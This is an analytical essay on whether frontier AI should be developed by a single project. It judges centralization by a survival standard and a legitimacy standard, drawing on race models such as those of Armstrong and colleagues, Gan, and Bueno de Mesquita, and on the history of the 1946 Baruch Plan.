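# One Project or Many: Centralizing Frontier AI Judged by Survival and by Legitimacy

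## What a single AI project is, and the two standards for judging it

A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some researchers and policymakers want to replace that competition with a single controlled organization. They usually argue that this would be safer, because developers who fear losing may skimp on precautions and a single developer would have no competitors. The usual objection is that whoever ran the organization might hold more power than any government has ever had, with nobody able to take it away.

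*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers make these systems by processing huge amounts of data on *compute*, the specialized chips and the data centers that house them. This process produces the *model weights*, a very long list of numbers. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the system.

Artificial general intelligence, or *AGI*, is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every mental task. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) assume superintelligence arrives and work out what good governance would then require. They picture cheap machines that could replace almost all human labor, including scientific research, with early versions quickly building better ones. A small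 lead could then become decisive, so people who take this prospect seriously care a great deal about how many developers there are and who they are.

*Loss of control* is an outcome in which people can no longer correct or stop powerful AI systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. In its account of the report, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes loss of control as a hypothesized risk in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control could be expensive or impossible. Assessing this risk is now a field of research, and Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) devotes a section to it.

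A *race* is competition in which each developer moves faster, or spends less on safety, for fear of being overtaken. Safety work takes time and money and sometimes reduces performance, so a developer under pressure has reason to do less of it.

### Four questions that define a single project

A *single project* is one organization that does all frontier AI development within a stated area. People debating the idea often have different arrangements in mind, which four questions help to distinguish.

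A single project means one developer in the area it covers, but there can still be many sellers. The project could train the underlying models and let many companies adapt them and compete for customers. Having one developer also doesn't guarantee an end to all racing, because teams inside the project may still race each other, as Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out.

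A single AI project could be controlled by a government, a company's board, its shareholders or a council of states. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a range from a monopoly held by a small group with great influence in the US government to an accountable body under thorough checks. It thinks the difference between good and bad versions matters much more than the difference between one project and several.

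A single project may or may not have *exclusivity*, an enforced ban on competing projects. Without a ban, a project can still be the only one, perhaps because nobody else can afford the compute, but that lasts only while the cost stays high. Exclusivity is more durable, and it requires someone to watch for unauthorized development and stop it.

A single AI project could cover a country, an alliance or the world. A national project removes domestic rivals but not foreign ones, and it may even spur them. Forethought thinks that merging Western efforts would probably lead China to speed up. So a "single" American project could still be one of two projects in a race.

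Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A private company could hold a legal monopoly in one country, and fifty governments could jointly own a laboratory without imposing any prohibitions. Much of the safety case for centralizing depends on the project being exclusive and on that exclusivity covering a wide area, and many people who like the idea of a joint laboratory have not agreed to either condition.

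### The survival standard

The *survival standard* measures how much a plan lowers the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of control, compared with what would happen without it. Who gives the orders, who profits and whether anyone voted matter only if they change that chance.

Two of Bostrom and colleagues' criteria are relevant here. The first calls for safety techniques that make superintelligent AI behave as intended without excessive cost or delay, and for general caution while such AI is emerging. The second, conditional stabilization, calls for somebody to take the drastic steps needed to avert a catastrophic failure of coordination if the world would otherwise suffer one. Their examples of such steps are intensive global surveillance, strict suppression of dangerous knowledge and the creation of a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that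 can defeat any threat to its own supremacy. Bostrom and colleagues claim only that the option of a singleton might have to exist, not that the world will need one. A worldwide project with exclusivity would come close to being a singleton.

A plan could meet the survival standard even if it led to a permanent dictatorship. If the few rulers in charge kept control of their AI systems, humanity would be alive, and some people could still correct and stop the machines.

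### The legitimacy standard

The *legitimacy standard* concerns the power itself: who granted it, who can check it, how its holders exercise it and how many people share it. The most useful starting point is Buchanan and Keohane's *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it has that right. Buchanan and Keohane write about the normative sense. On their account, an institution needs more than usefulness to be legitimate. People must also have a reason to respect its rules, or at least not to obstruct them, even when they doubt a particular rule. Legitimacy does not require full justice, because people disagree too deeply about what justice is and because progress toward it needs working institutions.

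Buchanan and Keohane designed their standard for bodies like the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Monetary Fund. It is lower than the standard philosophers usually set for states, because such bodies generally do not wield coercive power. The stronger conception of legitimacy used for states includes a right to use coercion to keep other actors out of the institution's domain. A project that forbade all rivals in frontier AI would be claiming that right, so it would have to meet Buchanan and Keohane's standard and also justify using coercion to exclude others.

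Four tests follow from their work, with some help from Bostrom and colleagues.

**Authorization.** A project is authorized if people with the standing to grant its power did so and continue to. Buchanan and Keohane defend a strong presumption that an institution is illegitimate unless rights-respecting democratic states give it their ongoing consent. They reject requiring the consent of all states, since a tyranny has no legitimacy to pass on and unanimity would give tyrannies a veto. They also reject requiring global democracy, because the world lacks both the institutions and the shared public for it. Even the consent of democratic states can mean little if they have no real alternative. A weak state can hardly stay out of the WTO, and a state that had to choose between joining an AI project and going without AGI would be no freer. Other people are never consulted at all. Bostrom and colleagues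 give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but still bears her share of the risk.

**Accountability.** Buchanan and Keohane say accountability requires a standard of conduct, information about whether officials meet it, and someone able to penalize them when they do not. An institution can be highly accountable in the wrong way. In their example, the World Bank has long answered closely to its biggest donors, which does little for the people who live under its policies. They therefore add that outsiders must be able to contest who holds the officials to account and for what. They also say outsiders should treat a persistent refusal to share information as a buyer would treat a used-car dealer who will not let a mechanic look under the hood. That test is hard to apply to an AI project, because protecting model weights from theft is an honest reason for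 some secrecy, and outsiders cannot tell it from a dishonest one.

**Fair process** requires officials to follow their own announced procedures, justify their most consequential decisions in public and give critics time to respond. Bostrom and colleagues instead judge process by its wisdom and technical understanding, its speed and decisiveness, and its ability to adapt rules and norms to new circumstances. A clever autocrat could score well on all of these. Speed in particular makes public justification harder, though Bostrom and colleagues also allow for slowing AI development until slower institutions can keep up. Their chapter does discuss legitimacy, consent, participation and accountability, but as principles that advanced AI might undermine. For example, if a "super-persuader" could talk almost anyone into almost anything, a person's consent would be poor evidence that a deal was acceptable.

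**The fourth test is that no small group gains unchecked control.** Bostrom and colleagues want wealth and power to become no more concentrated than necessary. Part of their argument rests on self-interest. They suggest that most people would prefer certain power over one life, their own, to a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 percent chance of none. Since nobody knows who will build superintelligence, most people should want power spread widely. Separately, their chapter calls for everyone exposed to the risk to get some of the benefit, and for a tiny fraction of the new wealth to go to widely appealing causes, such as a basic income for all. They acknowledge that one extremely powerful actor with a little generosity could fund those causes. Such an actor would still fail this test, however much it gave away.

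The legitimacy tests can be met to different degrees, and they apply to companies as well as governments. Bernstein (2015), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, notes that scholars have examined legitimacy problems in private and mixed public-private governance. The tests also depend partly on results. Buchanan and Keohane include comparative benefit among their conditions, so an institution has a weaker claim to rule if it cannot do the job that justified its creation or if a feasible alternative would clearly outperform it. A single project that took power in the name of safety but made nobody safer would therefore fail both standards.

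### A prediction and a judgment

People who object to concentrated control over AI often mix two complaints. One is a prediction that tyranny becomes more likely when few people hold the power. The other is a judgment that the arrangement is wrong even if its rulers turn out to be kind. Forethought makes both within a few lines. It judges that leaving most people with less influence is unfair, and it predicts that concentration raises the risk of a coup and a permanent dictatorship.

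One way to tell the prediction from the judgment is to imagine a guarantee that the rulers will always behave well. The prediction would then lose its force, but the judgment would be just as strong. Philosophers call the condition that remains *domination*, which means being subject to another's unchecked power, even if that power is used kindly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that several competing developers carry a 10 percent chance of permanent loss of control and a 1 percent chance of lasting dictatorship, while a single project carries 4 percent and 9 percent. The survival standard favors the single project because it has the lower chance of loss of control. Somebody who thinks dictatorship nearly as bad as extinction would add the two risks and favor the competitors, whose total is 11 percent against the single project's 13. Better evidence could change that person's mind, as could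 a design that cut the single project's risk of dictatorship to 2 percent. Neither would persuade somebody who objects that the project is illegitimate, because that objection doesn't depend on how likely dictatorship is.

Bostrom and colleagues find the same split in the value of political participation. People may value taking part because it brings more information into a decision or gets their interests counted, and a sufficiently capable AI might someday do both without asking anyone. People may also value it for its own sake. Bostrom and colleagues write that this reason might survive, or that participation might come to seem "quaint and perverse" once it only made outcomes worse, and they leave the question open.

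### Survivors and emergencies

Defenders of the survival standard argue that it comes first because legitimacy presupposes survivors. An extinct species has no citizens to consent and no officials to hold to account, so a plan that fails on survival also fails on legitimacy. The literature on legitimacy offers some support for this view. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, holds that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even if they are neither democratic nor the product of free and fair agreement. Buchanan and Keohane allow that, in extraordinary circumstances, an institution might fail one or two of their substantive conditions and still reasonably count as legitimate. They describe a case in which there is no feasible alternative, the prospect without the institution is "sufficiently grim", and there is reason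 to believe that the institution has the resources and political will to correct its faults. The survival argument fits the grim prospect well, but it does not show that a more legitimate plan would fail to keep people alive, or that a single project would correct its faults.

The general argument on the other side is that rulers have often claimed exceptional power for an emergency and then kept it. The German decree that suspended civil liberties after the Reichstag fire of February 1933 stayed in force until the regime fell in 1945. Egypt's government declared a state of emergency after President Sadat's assassination in 1981 and lifted it in 2012. AI could make this pattern worse for two reasons. Forethought argues that competing developers limit each other whether they want to or not, whereas the checks on a single project would depend on policy, which is easier to reverse. Bostrom and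 colleagues argue that rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials who were willing to go along with them, and that automated security and surveillance could let a regime sustain itself without that wider support.

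## Does having fewer developers lower the risk? What race models show

The simplest argument that a single project is safer is that each additional developer adds another chance of catastrophe. Suppose each developer of AGI has a 5 percent chance of causing one. With four developers, the chance that all of them avoid catastrophe is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5 percent, so the total risk is about 18.5 percent. In general, if k developers each carry a risk p, the total risk is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

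People who make this argument sometimes describe AI development as drawing balls from an urn, an image Nick Bostrom used for invention in general. Some balls are AI systems that do what people intend, others are systems that don't, and every developer that reaches AGI draws one. One bad ball could be catastrophic, because attacking may be easier than defending, and a good system built three months earlier might not protect anyone from a bad one. The best policy would then be to draw rarely, inspect each ball before drawing another, and use the good systems for safety research that improves the odds of the next draw. The argument doesn't depend on a race, since four developers in no hurry would still draw four balls.

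The 18.5 percent figure holds only if the four risks are independent. Developers use similar methods, so a flaw that ruins one system might ruin them all. If each developer's 5 percent risk came entirely from a shared flaw, four developers would be no more dangerous than one. If the chance of a shared flaw were 3 percent, and each developer's own mistakes raised its total risk to 5 percent, the combined risk from four developers would be about 10.8 percent.

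Shared methods therefore weaken the urn argument, but they may also make racing worse. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model firms deciding when to deploy a risky technology. They find that the advantage of moving first can push firms to deploy too early, and that this is more likely when the firms' technologies are more alike. Firms in the model can also wait too long, each hoping to learn from a rival's experiments.

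The calculation also gives the single project the same 5 percent risk as each developer it replaces. Without competitors, the project might take more care, or it might inherit the habits of the most careless company. In this example, it would have to be nearly four times as dangerous as one of the original developers before merging raised the total risk.

Critics of centralization reply that several attempts also mean several chances of success. One developer might find a reliable way to keep AI under control and share it. Or it might prove that standard training methods produce systems that seek power, which would give other developers and regulators a reason to act. Suppose each project has a 40 percent chance of finding a reliable method. A single project would fail 60 percent of the time, while four independent projects would all fail only about 13 percent of the time. Whether this outweighs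 the extra risk depends on whether the discovery would spread, and companies have commercial reasons to keep valuable methods to themselves. It also depends on whether the world could survive one developer's failure in the meantime. That seems more likely with weaker systems, so the case for several attempts gets worse as AI gets more powerful.

### The first race model

The urn argument treats each developer's risk as fixed, but in a race model, developers choose how much risk to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) presents an early race model that economists still cite.

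In one race model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if another team wins and that team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

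In the simplest case nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Consider a team that cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth e if the AI works, which happens with probability s, so the expected gain is εse/µ.
- If it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n, a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.

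Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost, at s = µ/(en). (If µ is at least en, they take complete precautions.) This is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). With µ = 1 and e = 1, it is 50 percent for two teams and 75 percent for four.

Enmity and the number of teams appear in this formula only as a product, so halving enmity lowers risk by the same amount as halving the number of teams. Four teams with enmity of 0.5 are as safe as two teams with enmity of 1. Armstrong and colleagues recommend both encouraging groups to merge and reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. Risk also falls as µ rises, because cutting corners then helps a team less relative to skill.

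The model's most surprising result is that more information can raise the risk. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, the risk is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and about 42 percent if everyone knows everything. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk.

Adding teams can also lower the risk, depending on what the teams know. If each team knows only its own capability and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent when µ is 1, but lowers it from 3 to about 1.3 percent when µ is 5. The risk falls in the second case because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

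### When firms race toward something they expect to be bad

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety instead of choosing a safety level. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. If total resources stay the same, merging firms reverses both effects.

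Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda also find a critical market size. When there are fewer firms than this, achieving AGI has a positive expected payoff for a firm. When there are more, the expected payoff is negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so while others are racing it may as well try to win (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, finds something similar for countries. The catastrophe counts equally in both countries' payoffs, so it cancels out of their decisions, and making it worse does not deter them.

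The critical size also determines whether extra money makes AGI safer or more dangerous. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, some of the money goes to safety and a catastrophe becomes less likely, but with too many firms the extra money makes a catastrophe more likely. If a plan merged companies and added government funding, the funding would help only if the merger brought the number of firms below the critical size. Otherwise, it would make AGI more dangerous as well as earlier, which could undo the good done by the merger. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that are left.

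Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments, since a merger that slows everyone down also delays whatever good AGI would do. They make the same limited claim about resource limits, binding commitments and a cautious public developer. A government project that put safety first might lead private firms to be more careful, so adding a developer could reduce the risk.

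### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much competition adds to the risk. His model follows three labs through a "takeoff" period, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent of compute, and what the lab learns from it lowers the danger at every later stage.

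Slowing down gives safety knowledge time to grow, but it also means more months spent with dangerous systems. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge matters more. If safety research produced no knowledge, neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down.

Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the cumulative danger before a lab will accept it. For a racing lab the answer is

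Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much the lab prefers earlier rewards. κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning commercial leadership, and π is that prize's share of the industry's final value. In his main case this comes to 8.3 percent a month. Ordinary impatience contributes 0.25 points. Another 0.5 comes from each lab counting only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and the remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize.

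Under a common rule, one research share applies to every lab, and Gan sets it to maximize the labs' joint payoff. No lab can get ahead, so only the 0.25 remains. The difference this makes is huge:

| | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs with no contest for the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

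Removing the contest eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points that a common rule would eliminate, or about 91 percent. But the contest's share depends on which cause is removed first. If each lab first had to count all the danger created by its own research, the risk would fall to 33 percent, and the contest would account for only 39 percent of the gap. The two causes multiply each other, because a lab that counts a third of the danger is three times as willing to take risks for any reward, including the prize. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent. When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, that average falls to 44 percent.

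The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about advanced AI. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research, and set κ to produce that result. So the finding that the contest dominates the 8.3 percent largely follows from that assumption. If takeoff lasted less than about 13 months, no value of κ would make the labs spend half their compute this way.

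The common rule also cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of compute, which is close to a halt. A rule that could delay takeoff by at most 12 months would leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

Gan's formula also gives the result for a single lab. With N = 1, everything except r disappears, so a single lab would behave just as three labs do under the common rule. This makes it possible to compare his figures with the urn calculation and with the simplest case of Armstrong and colleagues' model:

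| Developers | Urn, 5% each | Armstrong and colleagues, µ = 1, e = 1 | Gan, main case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 6% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 50% | 53% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 67% | 75% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 75% | 81% |

The percentages depend on invented inputs, but the way risk changes with each merger is informative. In the urn calculation, each merger removes about the same amount of risk. In both race models, going from two developers to one reduces risk far more than any earlier merger, because it ends the race. An earlier model, Polborn (2025), goes further. In it, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and each additional one makes the players less reckless, so going from five developers to two would be worse than doing nothing. A merger of all American companies might stop at two developers, because it would leave a rival project in China.

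### What needs one project and what needs only a common rule

In Gan's model, a single lab does no better than a common rule, provided the rule limits speed and binds every lab. If one lab alone cut its research to the coordinated level, its two rivals would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the risk would be 57 percent. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, racing labs would put the other 75 percent into capability research, and the risk would be 54 percent. A common rule that also limited speed would lower it to 4 percent. Gan therefore expects the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not pace, to leave the race as it is.

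Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint by one company, finding that rivals should slow down if it can convincingly commit to more caution. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize. When the prize is small relative to what each lab would keep anyway, a little restraint by one lab makes the others speed up.

Gan's other remedy, close to the opposite of a single project, is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and each lab would bear all the danger its research added, so all of them would choose the coordinated pace. He notes that in practice labs release findings late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read whatever is public. His model also covers only the danger of AI escaping control, so it leaves out harm from criminals or terrorists who use the published findings.

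Firms may slow down even without a merger or a rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. Disaster, which would permanently end both firms' profits, becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, and if it is high, pacing is. In between, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A bigger danger matters here, though not in Tan's model, because the leading firm can reduce the danger by pausing.

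Both firms can be better off pacing even when the risk from racing is quite low. Suppose racing at top speed would make both firms' profits grow by 4 percent a year, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, pacing is worth more to them than racing once the risk from racing is equivalent to about 2 percent a year. Each firm would still like to pull ahead alone, but holds back because the other would respond.

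Pacing depends on firms being able to see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh find that it is harder to sustain when new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of capabilities increased the risk, but the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to one another. Frontier developers make decisions continually, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide to whether transparency helps.

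Only the urn argument is directly about the number of projects, and even there a project is not the same as a draw. One project that trained ten dangerous systems would draw ten balls, and a regulator that had to approve every training run could limit the draws without merging any projects.

The best remaining argument for merging is that a common rule for separate labs would need enforcement, because a lab could improve its chances of winning by secretly speeding up. A single project with exclusivity would have no other lab in its territory to catch. But exclusivity needs enforcement too, and hidden newcomers may be harder to find than three companies with known data centers.

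### Who controls the winner

None of these models has a variable for how the winner treats everyone else, so a project that built superintelligence safely and then used it to rule the world would count as a complete success. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a working AI is a success whoever owns it, and the public has no payoff. The labs in Gan's model maximize their own final value. He leaves out consumers and any losses that a catastrophe would cause outside the labs, and he counts danger only until the end of takeoff.

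Control does affect survival in these models, though, in two ways, the first of which is through enmity. With µ = 1, five teams with enmity of 0.4 run a 50 percent risk, and so do two teams with enmity of 1. If five companies that could live with each other's success merged into two blocs that each dreaded being ruled by the other, the mergers would not have lowered the risk. A project that outsiders had some say in, and whose benefits they expected to share, would presumably provoke less enmity, so legitimacy could make a project safer.

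Impatience also affects the risk. In Gan's model, a single lab's pace depends only on r, the rate at which it discounts the future, which he sets at 3 percent a year. He doesn't consider a more impatient controller, but his figures imply that a discount rate of 9 percent would raise the chance of catastrophe from 6 percent to 12 percent. A discount rate of 33 percent, which might describe a leader who expects to lose office soon, would raise the chance to 33 percent.

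## The Baruch Plan of 1946: an international monopoly that was refused

Race models can estimate what merging rivals would achieve, but not whether the rivals would agree to merge. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if every country let one international authority own or control all dangerous atomic work. The Soviet Union refused, and in August 1949 it tested its own bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the negotiations for lessons about AI.

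### The Atomic Development Authority

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to create a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the American government needed a proposal to bring to it. Secretary of State James Byrnes gave the job to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee turned to a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity agency. The board, whose leading physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, finished its report in March 1946.

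*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, concludes that it would be unrealistic to rely on a treaty outlawing the bomb, even with international inspectors. A plant that makes fuel for power stations may also be able to make material for bombs, so an inspector would have to guess what its owners intended. If only the international authority may run such plants, any other plant is a violation, whatever its owners intend. The same reasoning would apply to a worldwide AI monopoly, whose inspectors would need to know only who was running a large training run, not whether it was dangerous.

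The proposed Atomic Development Authority would have owned or leased the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operated every plant that could make bomb material. It would also have done research, including on weapons, so that it knew enough to recognize a secret program. Countries could have kept their own research laboratories and power stations, which the Authority would have licensed, inspected and supplied with fuel.

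Any country that seized the Authority's plants would have had a head start on a bomb. The consultants therefore wanted to spread the plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that none would hold most of them if the Authority collapsed. This made joining less risky, but a collapse could then start a race among several countries that each had a working plant. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the UN, estimated that seizing a plant might cut the time a country needed to build a bomb from several years to 12 months or less.

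The consultants also put a lot of hope in "denaturing", which meant mixing another isotope into reactor fuel to make it hard to use in a bomb. They admitted that a skilled team could reverse the process. Other scientists and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, called the idea impractical, and they turned out to be right.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Baruch, a financier, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote parts of their plan before he presented it on June 14, 1946.

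Baruch's best-known change would have stopped countries from vetoing their own punishment. Under the UN Charter, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could each veto any penalty. In his speech, reproduced by Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He wanted a treaty to fix penalties in advance for offenses such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Zaidi and Dafoe say the possible punishments included atomic attack.

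Baruch also made the order of events more favorable to the United States. The consultants had already left the handover of American bombs until the end, without saying when the United States would stop making new ones. Under Baruch's version, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005), the United States would give up its stockpile only once no other state could build a bomb. He also insisted that a survey of Soviet resources come first, before the Americans had to reveal anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then withdrawn without losing much.

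Baruch's third change was to shift mining and refining toward private industry. The consultants had wanted the Authority to do all of that work.

### The Soviet counterproposal and the vote

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed roughly the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy their existing bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. Violations would be a crime against humanity, but each country would set its own penalties. Two committees under the Security Council would handle information exchange and compliance, and the permanent members would keep their veto. Since only the United States had bombs, it would have had to disarm first and trust other countries to keep their word. Historians believe that the Soviet government did not expect the Americans to accept.

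On December 31, 1946, the UN commission approved Baruch's proposal by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The abstentions were in effect a veto, since the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, the official Soviet reason was that the proposal did not prohibit the bomb. Delegates kept up a token debate into 1948.

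### What the plan would have done about the arms race

If every country had joined and obeyed, there would have been no national bomb programs left to race. Without the plan, the number of nuclear bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, and Britain, France and China had all tested their own by the end of 1964. Humanity has survived those arsenals so far, so the monopoly wasn't strictly necessary. But a working monopoly would clearly have been better by the survival standard, because it would have removed a great deal of danger.

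The standard much less clearly favors trying to impose the monopoly. Baruch's penalties were for countries that signed the treaty and then broke it, and Stalin never signed. The only way left to make the monopoly exclusive was force, and some Americans wanted to use it. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for the United States to threaten to bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Several American generals also favored preventive war.

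The United States probably couldn't have carried out the threat. It had 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and its planners didn't know where many of the targets were. An attack would probably have led to a Soviet invasion of Europe and, by Zaidi and Dafoe's crude estimate, millions of Soviet deaths. Enforcing a plan meant to prevent atomic war could therefore have started one. Anyone who proposes exclusivity for AI faces the same problem if a powerful country refuses to join.

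### Why Moscow saw American control

The United States and its allies dominated the UN. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote that any controlling organization would be "in reality, probably… American". The commission's vote gives his view some support. The Soviet Union could count on only one of the other eleven members, and without a veto it might have lost any vote on whether it had broken the rules by a similar margin.

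Baruch also had good reason to oppose the veto, because a country that can veto its own punishment has hardly agreed to anything. But the veto mattered less than either side thought. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace all saw that if a country seriously violated the treaty, the others could go to war without the Security Council's permission. Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he had little room to compromise, so he antagonized Moscow over a rule that would have added almost nothing to enforcement.

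The order of the plan's steps was a more serious grievance. Wallace complained to Truman that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. The plan asked it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. *Pravda* published a similar objection, that the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process. Moscow also had reason to fear that inspectors would identify targets for an American attack.

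The Americans wanted to keep their bombs until last because they had sent most of their soldiers home and thought they needed atomic weapons to deter the much larger Soviet army in Europe. Any order of steps would have exposed one side or the other, and Baruch chose one that put nearly all the early risk on the Soviet Union.

The plan does better on authorization than Soviet complaints suggest, because it would have been a treaty that countries could ratify or reject. By Buchanan and Keohane's test, a refusal by a dictator like Stalin would count for little. The plan is weaker on accountability, because Baruch's speech left the Authority's limits to a later charter and Baruch didn't explain in it who could dismiss the managers. It does worst on unchecked power. Until the last bomb was gone, every other member would have depended on the restraint of the United States, the only country that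 still had bombs, and that would have been domination even if the United States had behaved perfectly.

### Would a fairer plan have worked?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that there were more than enough causes to produce it. After August 1945, Stalin committed himself to building a bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Documents in Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. On the American side, Baruch and his associates preferred no deal to a compromise because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. So the Soviet objections were reasonable, but they probably didn't decide the outcome.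 We can't judge from this episode how a fairer plan would do with two governments that wanted an agreement.

American overconfidence about the nuclear lead may be the most useful lesson for AI. In 1944 the government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves usually said twenty. His estimate relied partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, so few people could challenge it, and Truman believed him. Secrecy also misled the military, whose war plan from January 1946 assumed that the air force had 196 bombs when the whole country had about seven. A government or company that expects to keep a long lead in AI has little reason to bargain it away, and secrecy makes mistakes about the lead harder to catch.

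Zaidi and Dafoe also think that inspection thorough enough to reassure one side can expose the other to attack. An AI agreement might have the same problem if inspectors needed to see how a rival's best systems worked. More encouragingly, they find that a radical idea became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima, though support for it was fickle and much of it had vanished by the middle of 1947. They suggest that people who want ambitious agreements should look for officials who are about to leave office, as Secretary of War Henry Stimson was when he argued for international control.

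In the blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), Signore Galilei concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. One example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957 and inspects civilian nuclear programs without owning them. It has probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but it did not stop the superpowers' arms race.

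### Is AI enough like atomic energy?

Many critics think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI, whether it is used to argue for an international authority or for an American project modeled on the Manhattan Project. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points to a difference in accountability. An American president can launch nuclear weapons alone, but voters elect the president, Congress can impeach, and officers can refuse an illegal order. The heads of AI companies answer to investors and have no democratic mandate. Private ownership would also complicate a new Baruch Plan. Truman could offer to hand over the bomb factories because the government controlled them, while a president today would first have to take control of several private companies.

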